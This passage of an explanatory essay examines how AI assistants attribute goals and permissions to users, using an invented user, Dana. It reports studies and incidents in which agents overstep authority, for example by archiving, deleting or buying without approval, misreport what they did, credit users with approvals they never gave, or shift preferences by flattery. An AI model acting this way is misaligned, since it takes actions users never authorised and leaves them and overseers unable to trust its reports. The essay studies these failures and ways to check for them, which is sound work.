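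The same thing could happen to Dana on a smaller scale. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she dislikes automatic archiving at first and would rate it at −5 a week, but after a week she gets used to it and would rate it at +2. She rates leaving the threads alone at 0 throughout. Over four weeks, archiving would total −20 by her initial rating and +8 by her later one, so whether it beats leaving the threads alone depends on which rating is used.

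| Whose ratings count | Total for archiving | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's at the start | −5 − 5 − 5 − 5 = −20 | Leave the threads alone |
| Dana's in each week | −5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = +1 | Archive them |
| Dana's at the end | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = +8 | Archive them |

If the assistant records in the first week that Dana wants archiving, the entry is false when it is written but true four weeks later. Someone who asked her at that later point, or watched how she used her mail, would wrongly conclude that the assistant had been right all along.

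Carroll and colleagues show that letting the user's initial ratings decide has its own problems. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie approves of while he still endorses some unhealthy thought patterns. It would go on encouraging those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. Making a system consider only immediate rewards doesn't solve the problem either, because some influence, such as clickbait, is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find a flaw in each. The most cautious rule permits a policy only if no version of the person would prefer that the system had done nothing. This protects Bob, but only by ruling out every policy except doing nothing. Under the same rule, Dana's assistant would have to leave her threads alone, since she dislikes archiving at the start.

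These results concern what a system would gain by influencing people, and they don't show that any particular assistant does so. But Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training chatbots resembles the last row of Dana's table. People compare a model's answers after reading them, so an answer can win by persuading or flattering the reader.

An assistant can also distort the evidence without changing what the user wants. Once Dana's old threads are in the archive, she no longer sees them, so she opens fewer of them, perhaps one a month instead of ten. The assistant may take the drop as proof that she never needed them. But if she would forget about hidden threads whether or not she wanted them hidden, the drop is equally probable in both cases and isn't evidence for either.

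### How often agents go beyond their instructions

A mistaken belief about the user's approval matters most when the assistant acts on it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user, Emily, who asks her assistant to look through her inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. It gives her a list, but she finds that it has also archived some threads and deleted a few emails without waiting for her decision. Emily loses nothing important, so a test that looked only for harm would not detect that the assistant had gone beyond her request for suggestions.

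To measure such behaviour, Zhang and colleagues built a test called AuthorizationBench. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and wrote a "contract" for each with three parts:

- the user's instruction
- the results that would count as completing the task
- the specific actions that the user had not authorised

The 44 cases were expanded with the help of language models into 286 tasks from ten areas, including office work, travel and healthcare. Each task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep, such as a vague instruction or a shortcut the user hasn't approved. The test environment doesn't block the unauthorised action, but the agent can always finish the task without it. The agent can also consult a simulated user, who refuses unauthorised proposals but doesn't volunteer where the limits are.

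The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. Reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high effort). Completed runs included an unauthorised action about as often as runs overall (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents took unauthorised actions more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

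Two of the ordinary pressures come from an assistant's own records. An expired instruction may still be in its memory and seem to apply, or the assistant may rely on information from an earlier session that looks relevant instead of checking the current situation. Dana's profile could mislead her assistant in both ways.

The 19.2% result gives Dana a reason not to infer her approval from the fact that her assistant acted, because agents in this test often acted without approval, including when they did the job well. The figure is not an estimate of how often assistants overstep in daily use, since the researchers built the tasks from known failures and added pressure on purpose. It might also be too low for these tasks, because the test counts only the unauthorised actions that the researchers had listed in advance. Nor is it the rate of self-supplied mandates, since an agent can delete a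 file without claiming that the user approved.

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of the runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of these, compared with 21.6% of the rest. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the odds of overstepping were 0.60 times as high when the agent had asked, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.75. This is an association, and asking may not have caused it. Some tasks may make agents more careful in general, so they both ask more and overstep less. Unlike Dana, the simulated user also always knew what it wanted and never got tired of questions. The researchers want studies with real users before anyone interprets the difference as a benefit of asking.

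In September 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in these tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. According to OpenAI, the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so progress on this may not carry over from one model to the next.

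### Why repeating a claim does not support it

Dana may find the same claim in her profile, a summary, a plan and the assistant's explanation of what it did, which can look like four pieces of evidence.

With *r* for the record and *g* for the goal, as before, write *m* for the assistant's report that Dana has that goal. The assistant has no access to Dana's mind, only to the record. Given the record, then, its report is just as probable whether or not the claim is true:

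P(*m* | *r*, *g*) / P(*m* | *r*, not *g*) = 1

The report can't contain more evidence about Dana's goal than the record does, and it may well contain less. She may learn something from the report if she hasn't read the record, but if she has, the report should not change her mind at all.

Suppose the assistant would write "Dana wants old threads archived" in her profile 60% of the time if this were true and 30% of the time if it were false. For someone who hasn't seen the record, the entry then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises even odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. The assistant consulted the profile to write its summary, plan and explanation, and all three would have repeated the entry whether or not it was true. Each therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 2 to 1. Three independent findings of the same quality as the entry would have raised the odds to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 =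 16 to 1, or 94%.

Dwyer's case is more extreme. His only message to Claude about the typos was a request to list them, so the "approval" Claude produced was hardly more likely if he wanted to publish them than if he didn't. When Claude later told him that the approval was his, it was repeating its own mistake.

Influence needs different treatment because the report and the goal do match. If Dana has come to like archiving, her saying so is good evidence of what she wants now, but poor evidence of what she wanted when the assistant first made the entry or what she would want if it had left her threads alone. To find that out, she would have to look at things it could not have affected, such as the filter she set up two years before installing the assistant.

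### Who can give an assistant authority

Human agents, like software, sometimes misreport what their clients have approved, and the law has a rule for this. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, is an influential summary of American law on people who act for someone else (the *principal*). Under Section 2.03, an agent has *apparent authority* to bind the principal when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has permission. The outsider must be able to trace that belief to something the principal said or did, such as giving the agent a job that normally includes such powers, and the agent's own assurance isn't enough.

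The House of Lords applied the same principle in *Armagas v Mundogas* in 1986. A manager at Mundogas, a shipping company, had agreed to charter a ship for three years. The other side knew that he had no general authority to make such a deal, but he falsely told them that he had obtained approval for this one. The Lords held that Mundogas was not bound, because the company itself had done nothing to suggest that he had that approval.

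When Dana's assistant cites "Dana approved automatic archiving" from its own summary, it is in the manager's position. To back up the claim, it would need a message she sent or a setting she changed. Wu and colleagues propose a similar rule for software agents, under which an instruction has the user's authority only if the user gave it or explicitly endorsed it. Web pages, stored notes and messages from other agents may inform a decision but do not have that authority by themselves.

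The legal rule was made to settle who bears the cost of a deal, and a court can find that a principal is not bound without asking whether the deal would have suited them. The comparison therefore helps with claim (3), that Dana lets the assistant archive without asking, but helps little with claim (2), that she wants the archiving. Principals can also *ratify*, or approve afterwards, what an agent did without authority, but this generally doesn't bind them if they were unaware of the important facts. By the same reasoning, if Dana clicks "Looks good" under a weekly report that doesn't mention the archiving, she hasn't approved the archiving.

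Someone might also defend an assistant by arguing that Dana *would* approve if she thought about it properly. In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", Isaiah Berlin criticised a political version of this argument, in which rulers claim to know what their subjects' "real" selves want and then ignore what the subjects say they want. Berlin accepted that it can sometimes be right to force people to do something for their own good. He objected to the further claim that they aren't being forced, because their real selves have already chosen it. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if he were different as what he does choose.

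The stakes in archiving mail are far lower than in political oppression, but the mistake is similar. If an assistant tells Dana "I think you'd be better off with a smaller inbox", it may be right, and she can still disagree. If it instead writes "Dana wants a smaller inbox" in her profile, it has recorded her agreement before she has given it. The assistant can still guess that she is a procrastinator who would love a clear inbox, but Berlin's argument is a reason not to treat that guess as her decision.

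### Goals that people form in conversation

A goal can be the user's own even if the assistant suggested it, because people often don't know what they want until someone suggests it. If Dana asks what she could do about her inbox and the assistant proposes archiving threads after 30 days, she may realise that this is what she wants. The goal is then hers, just as a dinner is her choice when she picks it from a menu. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that influence may be the main reason for using an AI system, as with a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

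Users' own ideas can also be a poor guide to their goals. Programmers call it the *XY problem* when someone asks for help with an attempted solution X instead of the actual problem Y, as when a driver asks for a louder stereo because the engine rattles. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with this by adding a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to tasks from six existing benchmarks. All five models tested did worse on most of the benchmarks. The largest drop was on a set of command-line tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. An assistant that never proposes a better idea than the user's can therefore fail the user badly.

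But the study is a good argument only for telling a user "I don't think that will fix it, and here is why", not for doing something else and recording it as the user's wish. The researchers could tell that the user's idea was bad because the goal in these tasks was fixed in advance and came with an answer key, which Dana's assistant doesn't have. They also had the users offer their ideas as suggestions rather than orders, so the agents were free to ignore them.

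It is therefore better to test whether the user later did something she probably wouldn't have done if she disagreed, rather than whether the goal came from the assistant. Suppose the assistant ends a long message with "I'll archive threads older than 30 days unless you object", and Dana doesn't answer. If 90% of people who like the idea would say nothing, and so would 70% of people who dislike it, because they never read that far, her silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. That raises the probability that she likes the idea from 50% to 56%. Suppose she instead replies, "Good idea, but only newsletters, and show me the first batch." If 20% of people who like the idea would write something like this, compared with 1% of those who don't, the ratio is 20 and the probability rises from 50% to 95%.

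Her reply also narrows the goal. The assistant had proposed archiving everything, and she agreed to archive only newsletters. If the profile still contains the original proposal, the assistant has attributed a broader goal to her than she adopted, even though they discussed the proposal and she said it was a good idea.

Some replies are weaker evidence of a user's goal than they seem. If the assistant had wrongly warned the user that her mailbox was nearly full, her "yes" would mainly show that she believed the warning. A "yes" to "As you asked, I'll keep archiving" is also weak evidence, since people sometimes accept wishes attributed to them that they never expressed.

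Dana can also adopt a goal without saying so. If she sets up the same 30-day rule in her work account, where no assistant is running, she has probably come to want it, no matter who suggested it first. But that would still not allow the assistant to archive her private mail unasked. Dana has to do something to grant permission, and the profile should record what she did and whose idea the rule was. The entry "Assistant suggested archiving after 30 days; Dana agreed for newsletters and wants to see the first batch" is one line longer than the current one, and she could check every part of it against her messages.

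## Splitting a reported goal into claims and tracing who introduced each

Dana can start checking her profile by looking up who introduced each claim about her. This check takes the least effort, and she can do it without working out what she really wants. For a permission, it may be the only check she needs, because a permission she never gave isn't valid just because it suits her.

The check has three steps:

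1. Split the reported goal into *requirements*. A requirement is the smallest part of a goal that someone can check by itself.
2. Find the first appearance of each requirement in the raw record, meaning the messages as each side sent them and the logs of settings and actions. The assistant's summaries, plans and profile entries don't count, since these are what Dana is checking.
3. Label each requirement according to who introduced it and how the user responded.

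| Label | What the raw record contains |
|---|---|
| Stated by the user | The user put the requirement into words, or into a setting, before the assistant mentioned it |
| Proposed and adopted | The assistant mentioned it to the user first, and the user accepted it |
| Proposed and never answered | The assistant mentioned it to the user first, and the user neither accepted nor refused |
| Without source | Neither side mentioned it to the other; it appears only in the assistant's own notes |

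If the user refused a proposal, the entry is simply wrong and needs no label.

Splitting comes first because one sentence can combine requirements with different origins. For example, Dana's assistant defends its actions by citing the summary line "Dana approved automatic archiving." This line contains two requirements, that the assistant archives threads and that it does so without asking. If Dana finds a message in which she agreed to archiving, she may accept the whole line, even though her message may cover only the first requirement.

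Dana also has to check the context of whatever she finds. A message from her may contain someone else's words, such as a pasted memo from a manager who wants everyone's inbox empty. She may have changed her mind in a later message. And because assistants sometimes mistake their own words for the user's, she should compare any message that grants a permission with the copy on her own device.

### What Dana finds

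Dana exports her conversations and searches them. (The messages and dates are invented.)

| Claim in the profile | First appearance | Dana's response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She wants to keep up with her mail | 3 March, in her own message: "I just want to keep up with my mail" | – | Stated by the user |
| 2. She wants the assistant to archive threads older than 30 days | 3 March, in the assistant's reply: "Shall I start archiving threads older than 30 days?" | "fine" | Proposed and adopted |
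| 3. She wants it to do this without asking her | 20 March, in the assistant's summary of the conversation | None, since she never saw the summary | Without source |

Dana didn't recall writing any of the three claims, but she had written the first, so her memory can't replace checking the record.

Claim (2) gets its label because she answered the proposal, although a one-word "fine" may be weak evidence of what she wants. The label describes how the claim got into her profile, not whether it is true, so the archiving filter she set up years earlier supports the claim just as strongly now that she knows the assistant proposed it.

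Reading Dana's "fine" as covering claim (3) is a reasonable guess, since archiving that needs her approval every time saves her little work, but the assistant could have asked. If Dana labels a requirement as hers whenever it seems to follow from something she said, she accepts without checking the kind of inference she set out to check.

Failing to find a source is stronger evidence that none exists when the record is more complete. Suppose Dana starts with a 50% probability that she ever gave the permission. If the export would include such a message 95% of the time, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 1, and the probability that she gave it falls to about 5%. If half of her conversations are missing from the export, the ratio is 0.5 / 1 and the probability falls only to about 33%. These figures are also illustrative, but the difference between them is a reason to find out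 what an export leaves out before relying on it.

### Letting software do the tracing

Three claims are easy to trace by hand, but a year of conversations may contain hundreds. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, present CoTrace, a program that uses language models to trace who shaped a goal. It represents a goal as a pair *g* = (*o*, *R*), where *o* is the desired outcome, such as a one-day itinerary for Manhattan, and *R* is a set of requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch. CoTrace works in four stages:

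1. **Actions and outcomes.** A model goes through the conversation in blocks of four turns and splits each message into its smallest acts, such as asking, suggesting or supplying code, with a supporting quotation for each. It marks each act as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither, and links it to an outcome.
2. **Requirements.** For each outcome, a model lists the conditions that somebody stated as binding. A condition must be mandatory, directly stated, pass-or-fail, and impossible to swap for another without changing what counts as success. "Ideally" and "maybe" don't qualify. The model also notes when someone creates, revises or deletes a requirement.
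3. **Influence.** The software picks out earlier turns that resemble the turn in which the requirement arose. A model then judges whether each act in them dealt with the requirement directly, prompted it indirectly or had nothing to do with it, and scores any influence from 1 to 5.
4. **Contribution.** The software adds up the scores.

In symbols, the contribution of speaker *p* in role *ρ* to requirement *r* is

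M(*p*, *ρ*, *r*) = Σ I(*a* → *r*)

where I(*a* → *r*) is the influence score of act *a*, and the sum runs over the acts that *p* performed in that role. Suppose CoTrace gives the assistant's proposal to archive old threads a score of 5, and Dana's remark about keeping up with her mail a score of 2 for having prompted it. The assistant then has 5 of the 7 points, or 71% of the shaping of that requirement. This share measures influence and not consent, so she still needs the labels to see whether she agreed.

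Kim and colleagues ran CoTrace on 638 public conversations with chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The chatbots did nearly all of the execution and 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task. In the three kinds of task compared, they introduced a larger share of the concrete requirements than of the goal-shaping: 33% in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

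Dana's profile has the same pattern. "Keep up with my mail" is an outcome with no pass-or-fail test, and every checkable requirement under it came from the assistant. Vague requests seem to encourage this. When Kim and colleagues had a model play the user and allowed it to be vague about what it wanted, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. In their simulations, assistants also fully carried out 35% of their own requirements in the same turn they introduced them, so the user could object to those only afterwards.

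Autonomous agents introduced far fewer requirements than chatbots, between 5% and 18%. These figures may understate the agents' influence, because CoTrace counts only what somebody puts into words. Kim and colleagues think that agents introduce fewer requirements partly because they act without announcing a plan. If an agent silently archives every thread older than 30 days, it has chosen a cut-off that its messages don't mention. Dana would have to look for it in the log of what the agent did.

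### How far to trust the labels

One of the paper's authors checked samples of CoTrace's output from 37 conversations and accepted 96.6% of 181 goals, 92.2% of 167 requirements and 95.1% of 184 influence labels. These figures cover only what CoTrace extracted, so a requirement it missed would not lower them.

Six of the nine errors in the influence labels credited the wrong party. In some of these, the user had given a broad goal and the assistant had derived a concrete requirement from it, but CoTrace gave the user most of the credit. In Dana's case, the same error would be to attribute the 30-day rule to her because she had said she wanted to keep up with her mail.

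The results also depend on the choice of model. GPT-5.2, which CoTrace uses by default for this step, traced 37% of requirements to the assistant, whereas the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B traced 77% to it. When Kim and colleagues corrupted up to 30% of the labels at random, the models' share of goal-shaping moved by less than one percentage point. This is reassuring for averages over hundreds of conversations, where random errors tend to cancel out, but much less so for a single claim or if the model is consistently biased towards one party. Dana can use such software to find the relevant messages, but she should read them herself before she accepts a label.

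Users' own impressions are not reliable either. Ten people planned a trip with a chatbot, rated each side's contribution on a five-point scale, and rated it again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. The shift of nearly 2 points mentioned in the paper's abstract was a 1.8-point fall in how much participants thought they had contributed to *carrying out* the work. Their ratings of who had shaped the goal moved in both directions. The rating of the chatbot's part changed by 1.6 points on average, but the net change was a fall of only 0.4. If CoTrace was right, some participants had apparently given the chatbot too little credit for the goal and others too much.

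The study had ten participants, who may have anchored on the numbers they saw, so it can't show which mistake is more common. Still, nine of the ten said they had noticed something new about the collaboration. One participant complained that the analysis ignored the mental work of choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. This objection is fair, and it is a reason to keep "proposed and adopted" separate from "proposed and never answered". The idea came from the assistant in both cases, but the user made a decision only in the first.

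### Scoring an inferred goal against a reference

Splitting a goal into parts also lets researchers measure how accurately an assistant infers goals, provided they know the right answer. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024) used existing recordings of people carrying out assigned tasks, such as buying a train ticket, on a website or phone. A model saw the screens and clicks and had to describe the task. The original instruction served as the right answer.

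They compared the two descriptions by asking whether each *satisfies* the other. Task A satisfies task B if every reasonable way of completing A also completes B. "Buy the earliest ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "buy a ticket to Edinburgh", but the second doesn't satisfy the first. Two descriptions match if each satisfies the other, and match partially if only one does.

Descriptions written by people matched the reference for 80% of the web tasks and 76% of the phone tasks. Of the two models tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on the web tasks, with 58%, and GPT-4 did better on the phone tasks, with 59%. Some descriptions didn't match because the goal wasn't clear from the recording. For example, if the task was to turn the WiFi on and it was already on, the recording shows someone looking at the WiFi settings.

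"Partial match" doesn't tell Dana which part is wrong. A later paper by some of the same researchers, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, uses a finer measure called BiFact. A language model breaks both descriptions into *atomic facts*, such as "book a flight", "to Los Angeles" and "on Friday", and checks which facts they share. Then

precision = shared facts / all facts in the inferred goal

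recall = shared facts / all facts in the reference

Suppose that Dana, before opening her profile, had written down four facts about what she wants the assistant to do: archive mail, archive only newsletters, archive only mail older than 30 days, and show her the list first. The profile contains three facts: archive mail, only mail older than 30 days, and without asking. The two lists share two facts, so precision is 2/3 (67%) and recall is 2/4 (50%).

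Low precision means the assistant added something, and low recall means it left something out. An omission can do as much harm as an addition. If the assistant drops the restriction "only newsletters", for example, it archives everything. Both measures give every fact the same weight, although "without asking" matters far more to Dana than whether the limit is 30 days or 35. She should therefore read the list of unmatched facts as well as the percentages.

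The comparison itself can go wrong. Berkovitch and colleagues tried GPT-4o as an automatic judge and found that it agreed only moderately with human judgements (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). BiFact also relies on a model, and Cohen and colleagues report that its scores vary slightly across repeated measurements (standard deviation 0.016).

Cohen and colleagues also found one way that unsourced requirements arise. They trained a small model to write a user's full goal from summaries of each click. The summaries sometimes lacked details that the correct answers contained, so the model learned to add details it had no evidence for. To fix this, the researchers deleted the unsupported details from the training answers. They also gave the model that wrote the summaries a separate field for speculation about the user's intent, which they discarded before the next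 step. Dana's assistant evidently did not separate out and discard speculation when it wrote its summary of 20 March.

A weaker test needs no reference. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone assistants, has a model judge whether recorded actions achieve a given intention and tells it to answer no if a critical step is missing. This can expose a goal that doesn't fit the record at all. But several goals can fit the same record, as with Dana's 40 archived threads, so a goal that passes may still be wrong.

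### Checking claims against event logs

Some claims about a user describe events rather than wishes, such as "Dana approved this on 3 March" or "Dana turned off confirmations". A reviewer may be able to check these against a log without interpreting her behaviour.

Carvalho, Krivic and colleagues (2026), in *User-State Verification in Conversational Commerce*, built such a check for shopping assistants, which sometimes tell customers that they have placed an order when they haven't. Ordinary software replays the shop's event log one event at a time:

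*x*ₜ = f(*x*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ)

Here *e*ₜ is the latest event, such as adding a shirt to the cart, and *x*ₜ is the resulting state, which consists of what is in the cart, whether checkout has begun and whether the order is complete. The assistant must state its claims about the customer in a fixed format. The software then compares them with *x*ₜ using four rules and flags any claim that breaks one. For example, every item the assistant mentions must be in the cart, in at least the quantity it mentions.

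The researchers, who work for Rezolve AI, tested four language models on 90 real sessions from two shops. Models that saw only a summary of the session made unsupported claims at rates of up to 8.5%. When they were allowed to say "unknown", they gave an actual answer only 15–27% of the time. When the prompt included the state computed from the log, they answered 84–99% of the time, and at least 99.5% of those answers were right. The last result mainly shows that models can repeat what a log contains, since the prompt gave them the answer. That is still useful, because a model that guesses from a summary does worse.

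The study also tested whether people notice such errors. In one scenario, the assistant's message was accurate except that it said checkout had begun, and 71% of readers judged it correct. Only 29% of those who saw the corrected version judged it correct. The study had 42 participants, recruited from the company and from personal networks, and this was the only one of five scenarios in which the corrected message did worse. Still, the result gives Dana some reason not to approve her assistant's account just because it reads well.

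For claim (3), she can check her mail program's log for a change to the confirmation setting, but she also needs to know who made it. An assistant that works through her account may leave entries under her name, so "confirmations turned off by Dana" could describe something the assistant did. The entry is independent evidence only if the log distinguishes her clicks from the assistant's, for example by device.

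A log can't settle claims (1) and (2) in the same way, because no event in it consists of Dana wanting something.

### What a signature proves

The strongest record of a permission would be one the assistant could neither write by itself nor alter later. Google announced a system of this kind for purchases, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure sign-in. In AP2, a "mandate" is a digitally signed document that records a permission, whereas Dana's mandate is the permission itself.

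AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The user won't be there when that happens, so the process runs as follows:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy and drafts the limits, such as the acceptable items, the permitted shops and the maximum price.
2. A *trusted surface* displays the draft. This is a screen controlled by ordinary software and not by a language model.
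3. The user confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the draft. The result is an "open" mandate, which only this agent can use.
4. When the agent finds the shoes, it signs a "closed" mandate for that particular purchase.
5. The shop and the payment companies verify the signatures and check that the purchase stays within the limits.

AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker because its designers assume that nobody can yet stop outsiders from manipulating agents with planted text. An agent that tried to spend $150 would fail the last step, whatever it claimed the user wanted. This check improves on a profile entry, which the assistant can write itself and then cite.

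A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key signed this exact text. The holder isn't always the user. In one version of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key, and shops rely on that company to have obtained the user's consent. The signature then proves that the company vouches for the approval, which is weaker evidence than a signature made with the user's own key.

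Even the user's signature doesn't show that she understood the text, which the agent drafted. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent writes the text after determining what task the user wants done, but the specification doesn't cover how it determines this. The agent may therefore misjudge what the user wants before any of AP2's safeguards apply.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. Suppose this agent had used AP2 and drafted the mandate "one shirt, up to $30". The user sees a shirt and the right price, assumes this is the search she asked for, and approves it with her thumbprint. Every signature is valid and the purchase is within the limits, so every check succeeds. AP2 has capped her loss at $30, but it has also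 created a signed record that she agreed to buy a shirt.

Luitel recommends that the agent's provider keep the user's original request next to the structured version, so that investigators can compare them. The comparison lets them trace each requirement in the mandate to whoever introduced it. The user specified "shirt" and "under $30", but the agent added the purchase, which contradicts her instruction. Without the original request, nobody could tell which requirements were hers. According to the documentation of UCP, a related standard for online shopping, parties may retrieve and verify a mandate months after the user signed it, when she may not remember what she thought she was approving.

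Luitel also points out that AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss in a dispute or how long companies must keep the evidence. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence from the user's request to the final charge.

Suppose Dana's mail program had a similar system, and the assistant had drafted "Archive threads older than 30 days; confirmation not required" for her to sign. Her signature would be nearly conclusive evidence that she had approved those words, but much weaker evidence that she wanted to give up being asked to confirm. If 95% of people who are happy not to be asked would sign, and so would 60% of people who would object if they noticed the last three words, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6. Her signature would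 then raise the probability that she is happy not to be asked from 50% to 61%. Dana could still be held to what she signed, as people often are with contracts they haven't read, so an assistant that drafts its own permissions has to make each one hard to overlook.

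## Asking the user without suggesting the answer

The record shows that the assistant proposed archiving threads older than 30 days and that Dana answered "fine". To find out whether she wants this, somebody has to ask her. If the assistant asks "You want me to archive threads older than 30 days, right?", she will probably say yes either way. An open question such as "What would you like to happen to your mail?" doesn't put words in her mouth, but people who answer open questions leave out things that matter to them. A better check starts with an open question and then has her choose between several possible goals. (Whether the assistant should interrupt her at all depends on what a mistake would cost, and is a separate decision.)

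### Why people say yes

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Including the swaps they reported only afterwards raised the figure to 26% at most. Some people justified their "choice" with a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

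A later experiment more closely resembled an assistant asking "right?". Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. When participants turned back to the first page, a strip of paper came off and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two statements next to the original ratings. The experimenter had them read these aloud and summed up with "so you do agree that...?" Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, and 69% of them accepted at least one. Slightly more than half of the participants argued for the opposite of their original view, clearly enough that three independent raters all agreed they had done so. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to object, but even when they had chosen 1 or 9, they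 missed 31% of the reversals.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with text written by AI. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. Four times, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain their choice. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. The study is small and used language models to judge whether each explanation contained an objection.

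People who don't object to a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran the experiment on a computer, with colour photographs for 41 people and faces for another 23. Each person saw eight swaps, and participants objected to 56% of the swapped photographs and 60% of the swapped faces. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick, showed them all the pairs and asked which had been swapped. Participants picked out 83% of the swapped photographs they hadn't objected to, but only 29% of the faces. Their pupils also widened when a swapped picture appeared, as pupils do in surprise, whether or not they then objected.

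Ten of the people who saw photographs never objected, and nine of these said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key. Some of the later identifications may have been good guesses, since people knew about the trick by then, and the results may not apply to experiments done by hand. Hall and colleagues had argued in 2012 that participants in their experiment were unlikely to have noticed the trick without saying so, because they could easily have blamed a misreading and seemed surprised when the trick was explained.

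The dispute makes little difference to the value of a "yes" as evidence. If Dana notices that her assistant has misdescribed her and lets it pass, the assistant still records her agreement. The experiments allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio for a "yes". If everybody accepts a true account of what they chose, the ratio is 1 divided by the share of false accounts that people accept.

| Experiment | False accounts accepted | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" |
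|---|---|---|
| Faces, swapped by hand (Johansson and colleagues) | 74–87% | 1.1–1.4 |
| Moral statements (Hall and colleagues) | 53% | 1.9 |
| Photographs and faces on a computer (Grassi and colleagues) | 40–44% | 2.3–2.5 |
| AI answers (Wu) | 91% | 1.1 |

A "yes" would therefore raise a 50% chance to between 52% and 71%. The upper end is probably too high for a single question, because people grew more suspicious with each swap, and only 10 of the 41 objected to the first swapped photograph. In all of these experiments, researchers also misreported a choice that people had just made, which is more like saying "As you asked, I'll keep archiving" than guessing at a wish they never expressed.

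The dispute matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. A user who notices a mistake but doesn't like to contradict the assistant may speak up if it makes disagreement normal, for instance by telling her that most of the answers it offers are wrong. But a user who doesn't notice the mistake needs to see the alternatives side by side.

A leading question can also change the goal it was meant to check. Wu cites experiments in which people's later choices of faces, and even their voting intentions, moved towards answers the researchers had planted. Grassi and colleagues suspect that ordinary changes of mind combined with fading memory explain these shifts. On either explanation, a user who has once agreed to the assistant's version gives less useful evidence when asked again.

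### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published a classroom demonstration with 39 of his students. He gave them a personality test and, a week later, handed each one a personality sketch with the student's name on it. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated how well the sketch described them at about 4.3 on average. He then told them that everyone had received the same 13 statements, most of which he had taken from an astrology book. One said that the reader tended to be self-critical.

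The sketch may have described the students accurately, since most people are self-critical at times, but they were mistaken to conclude from the fit that the test worked. Forer also had no comparison group, and his students had reason to trust a sketch from their own teacher. Later experiments addressed some of these problems. In their 1985 review of those experiments, D. H. Dickson and I. W. Kelly reported that people more readily accept a sketch that is flattering or that they believe was written for them personally.

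Claim (1), that Dana wants to keep up with her mail, is a statement of this kind. It is true, and she said it herself, but nearly everyone with an inbox would agree with it, so her agreement doesn't show that the assistant knows anything about her in particular. If she trusts the rest of the profile because she recognises herself in claim (1), she makes the same mistake as Forer's students.

People can also feel understood by an AI system for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study in which 500 people had short conversations with a flattering AI system, a neutral one and a challenging one. When they had to choose one to go on talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. These participants were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more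 likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. The result doesn't show whether any of the systems had understood them, but it is a reason not to let a friendly assistant ask whether it has understood its user.

### What an approval click is worth

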